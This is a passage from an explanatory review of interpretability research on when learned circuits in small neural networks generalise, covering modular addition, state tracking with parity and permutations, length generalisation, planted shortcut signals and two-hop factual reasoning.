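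The sine networks stayed almost perfect on sums far longer than those in training, while the ReLU networks fell to chance. Huang and Li also prove that a ReLU network of this kind can't be exact at two different lengths unless the lengths leave the same remainder when divided by p. The sums 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 show why. Their inputs are counts of two 1s and three 1s, so the second input is 1.5 times the first. Without biases (added constants), a ReLU network multiplies all its scores by 1.5 as well, so the same answer scores highest both times even though the correct answers are 2 and 3.

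A sine repeats after every full turn, however large its input, so a sine network with biases needs only two hidden neurons to be exact at every length. A ReLU network can imitate a wave over the range of values it met in training, but the imitation need not continue beyond that range. Here, the premise that every quantity stays in range fails because of the type of neuron. But Huang and Li varied the type of neuron, so their result doesn't show that finding a Fourier circuit on short sums would predict success on long ones.

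Evidence from transformers is thinner. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports Fourier features in a transformer that adds four numbers, but the model was trained on sums of four. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024), a theoretical analysis, considers longer numbers rather than more numbers. It predicts that transformers which read numbers digit by digit can handle longer ones perfectly if the modulus p divides a power of ten, and will struggle if it doesn't. This is because only the last two digits affect the answer when p = 100, whereas every digit does when p = 113.

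Transformers have passed at least one out-of-distribution test in modular arithmetic. In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) trained them on many functions of the form ax + by mod p, with worked examples in the prompt, and tested them on functions with other values of a and b. The models succeeded on the new functions if they had trained on enough different ones. In deeper models, this ability appeared and then faded as training continued, so the researchers had to stop training early to keep it.

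### Leaving out part of the table

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, repeated the experiment of Zhong and colleagues, changing only which pairs they held out. Instead of a random fifth of the pairs, they held out a square in the middle of the table, containing every pair in which both numbers were between 21 and 37. This left about 92 per cent of the table for training, more than the 80 per cent that had been enough for perfect accuracy with a random split. All five transformers they trained had a region of low accuracy inside the square.

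A clean Fourier circuit should correctly add the pairs in the held-out square. Each number from 21 to 37 still appeared in training with 42 partners in each position, which is more than enough for the model to learn its angle on the circle. Once two numbers have the right angles, the circuit adds them the same way as any other pair.

Hu and colleagues conclude that even networks that grok may depend on having seen similar cases. They found similar holes when they fine-tuned GPT-2 on modular addition with p = 113, but they measured accuracy and did not examine the circuits. The five transformers may never have formed a Fourier circuit, since a different training set can lead to a different mechanism, or they may have formed one that other parts of the network overrode inside the square. The first case would be consistent with the hypothesis, because the models that failed lacked the general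 circuit. The second would count against predicting robustness from the circuit's presence alone. Running Nanda's ablations on models trained without the square could distinguish the two.

### A circuit can be present without controlling the output

Finding Fourier structure in those five models wouldn't settle the matter. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained ReLU MLPs with one hidden layer on 30 per cent of the table for p = 97, and corrupted up to 30 per cent of the training labels. At the highest noise level, the networks scored 0.40 per cent on held-out pairs, worse than guessing.

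The networks' weights nevertheless contained most of the right algorithm. In the neurons with a clear wave pattern, the input weights for a and b and the output weights all had the same frequency. The phase of the output wave (how far it is shifted) was the sum of the phases of the two input waves, which is the relation a network needs to add angles. Swaroop read the main frequency and the phases from each neuron, then replaced the learned weights with perfect waves. The resulting idealised network scored 95.8 per cent.

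When Swaroop applied the procedure to random weights, the result was no better than chance, so the frequencies and phases must have come from the trained network and not from the procedure itself. Idealised versions also did better than the networks themselves early in training without any label noise. When the networks had just memorised their training pairs, they scored zero on held-out pairs, while their idealised versions scored 85 per cent.

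In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) found a similar gap in ReLU MLPs with p = 31 using a less invasive method. They left the hidden layer unchanged and fitted a new output layer using only the training pairs. The refitted network reached 90 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs more than 3,000 training steps before the original network did.

The idealised network that Swaroop built scored 95.8 per cent, but the trained network still got nearly everything wrong. A researcher who looked only for matching frequencies and phases would have predicted that the trained network would succeed, and would have been wrong even in distribution. The idealised version works because it discards everything else in the weights, including whatever the trained network used to fit the corrupted labels. Predicting a network's behaviour from a circuit therefore also requires measuring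 how much the circuit contributes to the output compared with the rest of the network, for example with excluded loss.

The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. When Swaroop replaced ReLU with tanh, another common activation function, the trained networks scored 99.6 per cent, but their idealised versions scored only 0.8 per cent. Many of the output waves were shifted by an extra half turn, so these networks were using a somewhat different algorithm. Someone who checked only for the expected algorithm would have wrongly concluded that the networks had learned nothing general.

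## Why do models that track a state perfectly fail on longer or skewed inputs?

The addition table for two numbers is finite, but strings of symbols can be any length. In many tasks on strings, a model has to track a state, such as which of three cups a ball is under after a series of swaps. A model with a general mechanism for updating the state should also work on strings longer than those in its training data. Small transformers often fail on these longer strings, even when they make almost no mistakes on strings like those they were trained on.

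### Tracking a state in fewer steps

Liu and colleagues study this problem using semiautomata. A semiautomaton has a finite set of states, a finite set of input symbols, and a transition function δ that gives the next state:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ),

where σₜ is the symbol at step t and qₜ is the state after it. Parity is a simple example. The input is a string of bits, and the state is "even" or "odd" depending on how many 1s there have been so far. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it alone. The state starts at even, and the string 1 1 0 1 takes it to odd, even, even and odd. The model has to give the state after every symbol.

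A recurrent neural network reads one symbol at a time and passes a vector from each step to the next, so it can apply δ once per symbol. A transformer processes all positions together in a fixed number of layers. If each layer applied δ once, a string of 100 bits would need 100 layers, but the transformers in these experiments had at most 16. To get the right answers, these transformers had to use a computational shortcut, which Liu and colleagues define as a solution whose depth grows more slowly than the length of the input. An enormous network could meet this definition by storing the answer to every possible string, so Liu and colleagues concentrate on networks whose width grows only polynomially with the length.

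One shortcut works for every semiautomaton. Instead of finding the states in order, the network works out what each stretch of the input does to the state. For parity, a stretch either switches the state (S) or keeps it (K). The network combines neighbouring symbols, then neighbouring pairs, and so on. Here it processes the string 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 0:

| Round | Effect of each stretch | Length of each stretch |
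|---|---|---|
| Start | S S K S K K S K | 1 |
| 1 | K S K S | 2 |
| 2 | S S | 4 |
| 3 | K | 8 |

The whole string keeps the state at even, which is correct because it contains four 1s. Each round doubles the length of the stretches, so 8 bits take three rounds, 100 bits take seven, and the depth grows with the logarithm of the length.

Parity also has a one-layer shortcut. An attention head that weights every position equally averages the bits so far, and multiplying the average by the number of positions gives the number of 1s. The MLP then turns this count into "even" or "odd".

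Liu and colleagues prove that similar fixed-depth shortcuts exist for all solvable semiautomata, which are those that can be built from counters that wrap around like a clock and memory cells that hold a value until something resets them. The depth depends on the number of states but not on the length of the input. For semiautomata that aren't solvable, such as the one that tracks every possible reordering of five objects, no fixed depth is enough at every length unless two classes of problems that complexity theorists believe to be different are the same.

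*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides state-tracking tasks into finer levels of difficulty. The easiest tasks only require a model to remember values that never change. At the next level, a symbol can overwrite a value regardless of what it was before. Parity is harder because the effect of a 1 depends on the current state. Reordering five objects belongs to the hardest level, which only requires that the number of states be finite.

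### Almost perfect on familiar strings

The proofs show that shortcuts exist, but not that training will find them. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 semiautomata, using random strings of 100 symbols. On each semiautomaton, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99 per cent accurate on new strings of the same kind. The models were trained on at most a million of the 2¹⁰⁰ or more possible strings, so they can't have memorised the answers. However, training was unstable, and some runs lost accuracy as they continued.

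These near-perfect models did worse on strings unlike those in their training data. In the parity training data, each bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, and accuracy fell as the share of 1s in the test strings moved away from half. Accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training, for both parity and bracket matching.

Unfamiliar positions explain only part of the failure on long strings. Liu and colleagues shifted the training strings to random positions, so that the model had seen every position used in the test. Accuracy on long strings improved but was still not perfect. Removing the position information had a similar effect.

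They suggest that the models compute parity by counting. In a string of 100 fair bits, the average number of 1s is 50, and the standard deviation is

√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5.

Most training strings therefore contain between 40 and 60 1s. If 80 per cent of the bits are 1s, the count is usually close to 80, six standard deviations above the training average. The chance that even a million training strings include one with 80 or more 1s is below 1 in 1,000. The MLP hasn't been trained to classify 80 as even or odd, and having learned the answers for 50 and 51 doesn't help unless it has learned the alternating pattern.

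To check this explanation, Liu and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of 1s in the string and found that the models were less accurate on counts rare in training. This supports the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because they did not trace a count through a parity model or change it to see whether the answer changed. They examined attention in models trained on another task, moving left and right along a line with a wall at each end. Some heads averaged over all positions and others located the walls, as in one of their constructions. They don't claim that the trained models match the constructions in general, and say they could interpret only a few simple models.

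If the models do count, whether their circuit seems general depends on how a researcher describes it. "Count the 1s, then check whether the count is even" works for strings of any length, so a researcher who found such a circuit might call it general. But if the second step works like a lookup table, it covers only the counts that occurred in training. The premise that every quantity stays in range fails again. Liu and colleagues point out that neurons with a repeating activation function, such as a sine, wouldn't have to memorise the pattern. This fits Huang and Li's finding that networks with sine neurons could add far more numbers than they had in training.

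An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, stayed perfect on both skewed and longer strings. So did a transformer with a scratchpad, where it writes down intermediate results to read later. Liu and colleagues trained this transformer to write the state after each symbol, and biased its attention towards recent positions. Both models can get the next state from the last state and the next symbol. For parity there are only four such combinations, which all occur constantly in training, and longer test strings don't add any new ones.

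The failing models used a computational shortcut that is exactly correct in its ideal form. Liu and colleagues argue that a partly learned version of such a shortcut can also be a statistical shortcut. A model that counts uses a quantity that isn't part of the task's definition, and it is reliable only for values of that quantity that the training data covered.

### Two ways to track a shuffle

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined the mechanisms more closely and compared how far they generalised. Their models read a sequence of permutations, each rearranging three or five objects, and had to give the objects' order after each one. Most experiments used Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, trained further on sequences of 100 permutations.

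Each model learned one of two mechanisms. The associative algorithm is the pairing method described above, with permutations in place of switching and keeping. The parity-associative algorithm first works out the parity of the final order. A permutation is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps to carry out, and even otherwise. The final order is odd if the sequence contains an odd number of odd permutations. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible orders, leaving three out of six for three objects and 60 out of 120 for five. The model then uses a version of the pairing method to choose among the rest.

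Li and colleagues used three kinds of evidence to tell the mechanisms apart:

- **Patching.** They changed the first permutation in a sequence, then restored the original activations for the first part of the sequence at one layer. In deeper layers, they had to restore longer and longer parts to recover the original answer, as the pairing method implies. In the parity-associative models, there was also a middle region where restoring the activations recovered part of the answer but not its parity.
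- **Probing.** They trained simple classifiers to read information from the model's activations. Parity was readable in the early layers of parity-associative models. In associative models, it was readable only at the last layer or not at all.
- **Attention.** They scored each head by how consistently it gave more attention to odd permutations than to even ones. With three objects, the highest score was 90.1 per cent in the parity-associative model and 3.3 per cent in the associative one. With five objects, the highest scores were 83.6 and 5.9 per cent.

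Every model that showed the associative pattern in the patching tests also showed it in the probing tests. Li and colleagues caution that although a model using one of these algorithms must produce the matching pattern, a more complicated process could produce it too.

Li and colleagues then measured the length at which each model's accuracy dropped below 98 per cent. The associative models tended to stay accurate on longer inputs. In the parity-associative models, the parity of the answer stayed correct at lengths where the full answer had started to go wrong, so the part that failed first was the one that chose among the orders with that parity. They suspect this part relies on memorisation or rules of thumb.

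The difference was clearest in five GPT-2 models trained on sequences of 10 permutations, then 25, then 50, then 100. After training on 25, all five were perfect at that length. Two of them, which learned the associative algorithm, could also handle 50 permutations without further training. The other three, which learned the parity-associative algorithm, could not.

This is direct evidence for the hypothesis, because models with the same accuracy on familiar lengths had different mechanisms, and the mechanism was related to how well they did on longer inputs. However, patching every model would have been slow, so in later experiments Li and colleagues classified models by how their accuracy changed with length. If they labelled the five GPT-2 models this way, the labels already contain information about generalisation, so it is less surprising that they agree with the results at 50. The comparison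 between models classified by patching and probing doesn't have this problem, but Li and colleagues report it only as a general tendency.

The associative algorithm didn't make models robust to length in general, either. Both types of model were perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, then got worse quickly. The algorithm combines permutations in pairs, so an ideal version in Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, could combine 2¹² = 4,096 of them. The trained models failed on much shorter sequences. Which algorithm a model had learned predicted whether it would do better, but not the length at which either type would fail.

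Li and colleagues could also influence which mechanism a model learned. Models first trained to predict parity learned the parity-associative algorithm, while those first trained on artificial documents in which some permutations tended to occur together learned the associative one. Two models could learn different mechanisms even when only the order of their training data differed. Using an extra training signal to make an early layer encode parity also produced the parity-associative algorithm. When the signal also made that layer keep a record of the original permutation, the models usually generalised better, although their mechanism was of the same type. Robustness therefore depends on more than which of the two algorithms a model learns.

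### Which tasks have a program for every length?

Another way to predict failure is to look at the task instead of the model. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) uses a programming language called RASP, in which each basic operation corresponds to something a transformer layer can do. RASP has no loops, because a transformer can't repeat a layer an arbitrary number of times. The paper's restricted version, RASP-L, also limits what a program can do with positions. A program can check whether one position comes before another or move to the next one, but it can't calculate the middle of a string.

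They conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

1. A single transformer could do the task at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program can do it.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

They tested four tasks for which they could write a short program and three for which they couldn't:

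| Task | Short program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Trained on lengths up to 60, nearly perfect at 150 |
| Find the most common symbol | Yes | Trained up to 10, half right at 60 in the median run |
| Copy a string without repeats | Yes | Trained up to 40, perfect at 50 |
| Sort numbers | Yes | Trained up to 35, strong at 50 |
| Copy a string with repeats | No | Failed |
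| Add decimal numbers | No | No better than chance with five extra symbols |
| Parity | No | No better than chance with five extra symbols |

Allowing symbols to repeat is a small change to the copying task, but it can change how the model has to copy. If no symbol repeats, the model can find the symbol it has just written in the original string and copy the one after it, which works at any length. If the string contains only a's and b's, that symbol occurs in many places, so the model has to keep track of its exact position in the string.

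Zhou and colleagues then used the conjecture to make hard tasks easier. People add numbers from right to left so that they can carry digits, but a model normally writes the answer from left to right. They reversed the digits and added labels to show which digits belonged together, so that a much shorter program could do the addition. Most models trained on numbers of more than 40 digits could then add 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran the whole length of the number. For parity, they had the model write the running parity after each 1. Most runs began to generalise to 50 bits once the training strings were longer than 35 bits. As they expected, a scratchpad lowered accuracy at finding the most common symbol, because the intermediate steps needed a more complicated program than the task itself.

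The third condition rules out statistical shortcuts. When every training example in the counting task had the same length, the models didn't generalise to other lengths at all.

The conjecture makes the same prediction for every model trained on a task, so it can't explain why two models trained on the same permutations generalise differently. Zhou and colleagues also say they are not making a claim about mechanisms, so a model that generalises need not have weights that resemble the program. For the counting task, however, they report some evidence that the trained models follow the program.

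*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. The learner looks at all inputs up to some length. Among the transformers that get them all right, it picks one that is close to the simplest, by a measure that penalises large weights and attention between distant positions. The theorem covers tasks that a single idealised transformer could do at every length using only local or repeating information about position. For these tasks, once the training inputs are long enough, the transformer the learner picks is also right on inputs twice as long.

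C-RASP is a language used to show which tasks qualify. Its programs count the positions that meet some condition and compare the counts. Checking whether a string has more 1s than 0s takes one comparison. Parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd or even, isn't a comparison of counts, because the answer changes with each additional 1.

The theorem doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be, and real training doesn't search for the simplest transformer that fits. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) raises a related doubt about the original conjecture, arguing that a large transformer with random starting weights mixes many computations together, so training may not easily find a short program even when one exists. Experiments have nevertheless mostly agreed with the theory. According to Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers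 (And How to Overcome Them)*, transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on tasks with a C-RASP program and to fail on tasks shown to lack one.

Kraus and colleagues ask whether writing out the reasoning removes these limits. In principle, a transformer that writes intermediate steps can carry out any computation. But they prove that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, length generalisation is still guaranteed only for problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. Reordering five objects is probably not one of them. In their experiments, transformers trained from scratch to write out their steps failed on longer versions of parity, permutation and logical formula evaluation tasks. Parity failed even though the theorem doesn't rule it out, so the format of the written steps matters as well as the difficulty of the task.

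They found two changes to the format that help. The first is to give each item its own label, as Zhou and colleagues did for addition, and to let the number of labels grow with the problem. The second is to write down changes instead of values. Suppose a variable starts at 0 and then becomes 1, 0 and 1 again. If the model writes only the values, it has to find the most recent one, which is hard in a long text. If it writes "0 to 1", "1 to 0", "0 to 1", it can count two changes to 1 and one away from it, so the value is now 1. Transformers can learn to compare these counts at any length. The scratchpad used by Liu and colleagues may have worked for a similar reason, since its bias towards recent positions made the latest state easy to find.

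Changing the architecture can also help. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) runs the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for harder problems, and reports better results on longer inputs than standard methods do. Repeating layers gives the transformer some of the step-by-step computation that a recurrent network has.

### Following a chain

In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), a one-layer transformer did extend a procedure well beyond its training examples. The prompt lists the links of two separate chains in any order, followed by a starting point. The model must name the last point on that point's chain, and it may write down other points first. Training rewarded only the correct final answer.

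Ran-Milo and colleagues trained the model on chains of 12 points, using only starting points at most four steps from the end. They tested it on starting points up to 11 steps from the end. It solved every test example by following the chain one link at a time.

Other methods could have earned the same reward. For example, the researchers prove that a model could wander back and forth along the chain and still almost always finish at the right end. They also prove, for a simplified version of the model and its training, that including easy examples leads the model to follow the links directly, and that this method works from any starting point. Without easy examples, the model learns almost nothing unless training lasts exponentially long.

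The method extends to longer problems because the model does the same thing at each step. It finds the link that begins at the current point and writes down where that link leads. An 11-step problem repeats this more often, but it involves no larger counts or new kinds of link, and the list of links in the prompt is no longer than before. The test therefore changed the number of steps without changing the size of the problem. The model's method was also unusually easy to identify because the model wrote out the points it visited.

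Easy examples also helped a larger model. Ran-Milo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to solve chains of equations whose answers were 0 or 1. When they trained it only on the hardest problems, at difficulty 15, it got 52.9 per cent of such problems right, barely better than guessing. Training it on difficulties 1 to 10 instead raised its accuracy at difficulty 15 to 91.6 per cent.

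### Planted signals

When a model fails on longer inputs, we can't tell from its score alone which rule it was following. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* by introducing the shortcut themselves. Their six-layer transformers evaluated nested expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. For example, to evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), a model doubles 2 to get 4, squares it to get 6 (the last digit of 16), and adds 1 to get 7.

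The experiment compared two ways of training models with the same architecture on the same calculations. One model could read the full written record of the calculation, including every earlier step. The other, called a recursive model, started each subproblem without that record and passed back only the answer.

In each of six experiments, the training data contained a signal that agreed with the right answer but had nothing to do with the intended calculation. In one of them, the result of a deeply nested step always matched the final answer, so a model could simply copy it. The signal was visible in the full record but hidden from the recursive model. Yang and colleagues then tested both models on expressions where the signal and the right answer no longer agreed:

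| Planted signal | Full record: accuracy in training conditions | Full record: accuracy with signal broken | Full record: answers that followed the signal | Recursive model: accuracy with signal broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a deeply nested step | 100.0% | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| Hidden number within the calculation | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| Combination of distant results | 100.0% | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
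| Combination of results near the answer | 100.0% | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
| Combination weighted by position | 100.0% | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Odd or even position of the answer | 100.0% | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

The full-record models mostly gave the answer that the planted signal indicated, whereas a model that was just confused would have given varied wrong answers. In some experiments, a sizeable minority of their answers matched neither the signal nor the right result, so the signal doesn't explain every mistake.

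Yang and colleagues also tested length without planting a signal. They trained both models on calculations whose full record was at most 595 tokens long. When the record was 25 to 50 per cent longer than that, the full-record model scored 24.5 per cent and the recursive model 99.3 per cent. When it was more than five times the training limit, they scored 9.7 and 76.4 per cent. The researchers suspect that the full-record model had again learned to use irrelevant parts of the record, but they had no known signal to check its answers against.

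In these experiments, the researchers identified the rule from the models' answers, without examining any circuits. They could do this because they knew which signal to break. With ordinary training data, someone would first have to discover the signal. Choosing a model by its accuracy on familiar data can even mean choosing the less robust one. In the experiment with the hidden number, the full-record model scored 99.7 per cent in training conditions and the recursive model only 90.3 per cent, but the full-record model got almost everything wrong once the signal was broken.

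## Why does a learned reasoning circuit reach new facts in one task and not in another?

In the state-tracking tasks, the prompt contained everything the model needed. Other tasks require a model to combine facts it learned in training. For example, a model that has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 should be able to give the year Barack's wife was born, even if no training example connected the two facts.

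Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained small transformers on two tasks of this kind. The models had to answer without writing out any steps. They learned a circuit that looks general on both tasks, but the circuit for only one task worked for facts that the model had never had to combine with others.

### Joining two facts

Wang and colleagues built artificial facts from 2,000 entities and 200 relations. They gave each entity 20 relations, each leading to a random entity, which made 40,000 facts of the form "Barack, wife, Michelle". A two-hop question consists of an entity and two relations, such as "Barack, wife, born in", and the model has to name the entity at the end of the chain. Michelle, who connects the two facts, is the bridge entity.

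The researchers split the facts at random into two groups. The combined facts, 95 per cent of the total, appeared in the training data both on their own and as parts of two-hop questions. The isolated facts, the other 5 per cent, appeared only on their own. The main experiment used 273,600 two-hop training questions, or 7.2 for every combined fact. The ID test used new questions that joined two combined facts, and the OOD test used questions that joined two isolated facts. To pass the OOD test, the model needed only to apply the two-hop rule, which it had been trained on with hundreds of thousands of examples, to facts it had memorised.

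After about 14,000 steps, an eight-layer transformer answered over 99 per cent of the training examples correctly, but its ID test accuracy had not risen above 9.2 per cent. That accuracy approached 100 per cent after about 50 times as many steps, another case of grokking. OOD accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps. Larger models and larger sets of entities didn't change this.

The speed of grokking depended on the number of two-hop questions per fact and hardly at all on the total amount of data. With 18 questions per fact, in-distribution accuracy reached 96.7 per cent before the model had finished fitting its training data, but out-of-distribution accuracy was still zero.

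### Two copies of the facts

To find out why, Wang and colleagues traced the circuit with the logit lens and a form of activation patching. They patched in vectors from questions with one token changed, such as "wife" to "boss", and counted how often the answer changed.

After grokking, the model answers in two stages:

1. The lower layers look up the first fact. By layer 5, the vector at the position of the first relation encodes the bridge entity, Michelle. The vector at the position of the second relation still encodes "born in".
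2. The upper layers combine these two vectors, look up the second fact and output 1964.

Changing the bridge entity's vector had very little effect on the answer when the model had only just fitted its training data, but a large effect after grokking. The logit lens showed the bridge entity at layer 5 throughout this period, so the first stage was already in place and grokking added the second. Before grokking, the model had probably memorised most of its answers without using the bridge entity.

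This circuit needs the facts in two places. The lower layers store all 40,000, because the model also has to answer questions about single facts. The upper layers have their own weights and can't use the lower layers' weights, so they need another copy of any fact that comes second. If circuit efficiency explains grokking here too, training eventually favours the circuit because two copies still take up less room than 273,600 memorised answers. But the upper layers store only facts that came second in some training question, since storing others there wouldn't have improved the model's training answers. The isolated facts never came second, so the upper copy doesn't include them.

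Suppose both facts about Barack and Michelle are isolated. The lower layers still find Michelle, and Wang and colleagues confirmed that layer 5 encodes the bridge entity and the second relation on OOD questions too. The model has also memorised Michelle's year of birth, but only in its lower layers. By the time it has found Michelle, the computation has passed those layers and can't return to them before the model answers.

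The two-hop circuit finds the bridge entity, then looks up the second fact. This procedure is right for every two-hop question, but the circuit relies on a table with missing entries, as do the parity models that seem to look up each count of 1s in a table. A researcher who described only the procedure might call the circuit general and wrongly expect it to work on isolated facts.

### Looking up both facts at once

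The other task was to compare two entities, for example by age. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each, and every attribute had one of 20 values. A question names an attribute and two entities, and the answer is one of three relations, such as younger, older or the same age. This time 10 per cent of the 20,000 facts were isolated. The model again grokked the ID questions, but it also learned to compare entities when both facts were isolated.

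The model can do both lookups at once because neither depends on the other's result. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, the lower layers write each entity's value at that entity's position, and the upper layers compare the two values. Both lookups use the same layers, so the model needs only one copy of the facts, and the isolated facts are already stored where the circuit reads them.

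The upper layers also have much less to learn here. They receive two values, each from a set of 20, which makes 400 possible pairs, and the training questions cover each pair hundreds of times on average. Isolated facts use the same 20 values. In the two-hop task, however, the upper layers have to connect a particular entity and relation to a particular answer, and training never required them to do this for the isolated facts.

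The comparison circuit could also use facts that were missing from the training data. In a harder version of the task, Wang and colleagues left out the attribute values of some entities and gave the model only a sample of comparisons between those entities and others. The model scored 99.3 per cent on comparisons between two entities whose values were both left out. It had the same circuit as before, and had inferred most of the missing values from the comparisons.

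### Testing the explanation

Wang and colleagues explained why one task fails after they had seen it fail. The tasks also differ in more than circuit layout, since a comparison has only three possible answers and a two-hop question has 2,000. The explanation would be more convincing if it also predicted new results. For example, it implies that an isolated fact should cause trouble only when it is the second fact in a two-hop question.

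Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested this with questions that mix an isolated fact and a combined one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the test, and also trained a model whose upper four layers shared their weights with the lower four. These are the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report:

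| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Model with shared layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Combined | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Combined | Over 80% | 97% |
| Combined | Isolated | Almost 0% | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Almost 0% | 84% |

Both teams found that an ordinary model learned to use an isolated fact in the first position only late in training. It never learned to use one in the second position.

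Ye and colleagues also kept some facts out of second place in the training questions. The model still saw these facts in first place, but it failed on new questions that needed them second. It did as well as before on all other questions. Facts that came second more often in training became usable sooner. With chains of three facts, the model could again use an isolated fact only at the start of the chain.

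Zhang and colleagues changed the model more directly than these experiments, which changed the training data. They gave layers 6 to 8 extra training on the isolated facts, using layer-5 vectors for the entity and the relation as input instead of tokens. These layers would receive such vectors halfway through a two-hop question. Accuracy rose substantially on questions whose second fact was isolated, even though the researchers added no two-hop questions about isolated facts. This is causal evidence for the explanation, because the circuit began to work on these facts once the upper layers had learned them.

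Zhang and colleagues also examined what the upper layers normally learn from single facts. When the question is just "Michelle, born in", the lower layers find 1964 by themselves and the upper layers only pass it on. A linear map reproduced almost everything the upper layers did with these questions. Stopping layers 6 to 8 from reading the entity's position hardly changed accuracy on single facts, but stopping them from reading the bridge entity in two-hop questions reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

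In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) suggest that the failure may also occur because the bridge entity appears too late for a second lookup. In their ordinary model, it appeared at layer 5 on ID questions, but only at layer 7 or later when both facts were isolated. This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' check of layer 5, possibly because the models had trained for different lengths of time. A late bridge entity can't explain why models also fail when the first fact is combined and only the second is isolated.

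The logit lens was a poor guide to whether a model could use the bridge entity. When Ye and colleagues' model had only memorised its training questions, the lens already decoded the bridge entity from layer 5 in 92.1 per cent of cases. Later, when the model could answer ID questions but not questions that began with an isolated fact, the lens still decoded the bridge entity from isolated facts 81.3 per cent of the time.

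A better sign was whether the model represented Michelle the same way whichever fact led to her. The vectors produced by combined facts became more alike as ID accuracy rose. Those produced by isolated facts became similar to them later, as the model learned to use an isolated fact as the first of the two facts. But similar vectors don't guarantee a right answer, because the upper layers must also have stored the second fact.

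### Running the same layers twice

If the failure comes from a missing copy, a model that uses the same weights for both lookups should need only one copy of each fact. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving the last four layers the same weights as the first four, so the model in effect ran the same four layers twice. It learned to join two isolated facts, though much later than it learned the ID questions.

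Kohli and colleagues got the same result with a four-layer transformer that they ran between one and eight times. It failed completely on isolated facts when they ran it once, but succeeded when they ran it twice. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as two runs, stayed at zero accuracy. Running the four-layer model four times cut the training it needed from about 7,000 passes through the data to about 2,000.

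Sharing weights also changes how the model represents the bridge entity. The first layers learn to process entities that the question names. To reuse those layers for the second lookup, the model has to put the bridge entity into a similar form. Zhang and colleagues compared the bridge entity's vector after layer 5 with the same entity's vector after layer 1 in a question that named it directly. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, was 0.81 in the model with shared layers and about zero in the ordinary model.

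Zhang and colleagues then tried to get the same benefit without sharing weights, by training the upper layers on the embeddings of all the facts. Accuracy rose to almost 100 per cent when only the second fact was isolated, but reached only about 4 per cent when both were. When only the first fact was isolated, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to about 6 per cent. The upper layers now had every fact, but they often couldn't use the bridge entity from the lower layers.

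Models with shared layers also need enough two-hop questions to learn from. Wang and colleagues trained their model on 12.6 two-hop questions per combined fact, and Kohli and colleagues used about 6.8 per fact. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) reports that models with shared layers failed on isolated facts when the training data had only two or four two-hop sentences per fact.

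Even when such a model gives the right answers, it may not be following the chain. Kohli and colleagues trained models on chains of up to 40 facts, and the models did well on chains of 80. But patching a 60-fact question showed that the answer depended mostly on the last few relations. Several entities could lead to the same one, so the number of possible answers shrank along the chain and the last few relations nearly determined the answer.

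The researchers then rebuilt the data so that no relation linked two entities to the same one, which made this statistical shortcut useless. After training on chains of up to 12 facts, the best models could answer chains of 19 if they ran their layers more times, but running them too many times made the answers worse.

### Right answers without the bridge entity

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether models with shared layers benefit from the long training that grokking requires. Their first model fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to find the right bridge entity on OOD questions, but its answers became reliable only after a million steps.

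For a second model, He and colleagues added training questions that paired each isolated fact in the test with a combined fact, with the isolated fact first in one question and second in another. They never paired two isolated facts. Within 300,000 steps, whenever this model answered a test question correctly, the right bridge entity appeared in its middle layers.

He et al. conclude that both models follow the same reasoning path. They think the path forms early for combined facts, and grokking gradually connects the isolated facts to it. Their main evidence is that the logit lens shows the bridge entity in both models. This comparison is coarse, since Ye et al. found that a model might not use an entity that is visible through the lens. But the two models also responded to new facts in the same way, which makes the conclusion more plausible.

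A third model was trained with extra questions that used isolated facts only in second place. Its accuracy rose late in training, as in ordinary grokking, but the right bridge entity didn't appear in its middle layers when it answered correctly. He and colleagues call this fake grokking. They don't explain how the model found its answers, and they tried only a few kinds of extra data, so it isn't clear when fake grokking happens.

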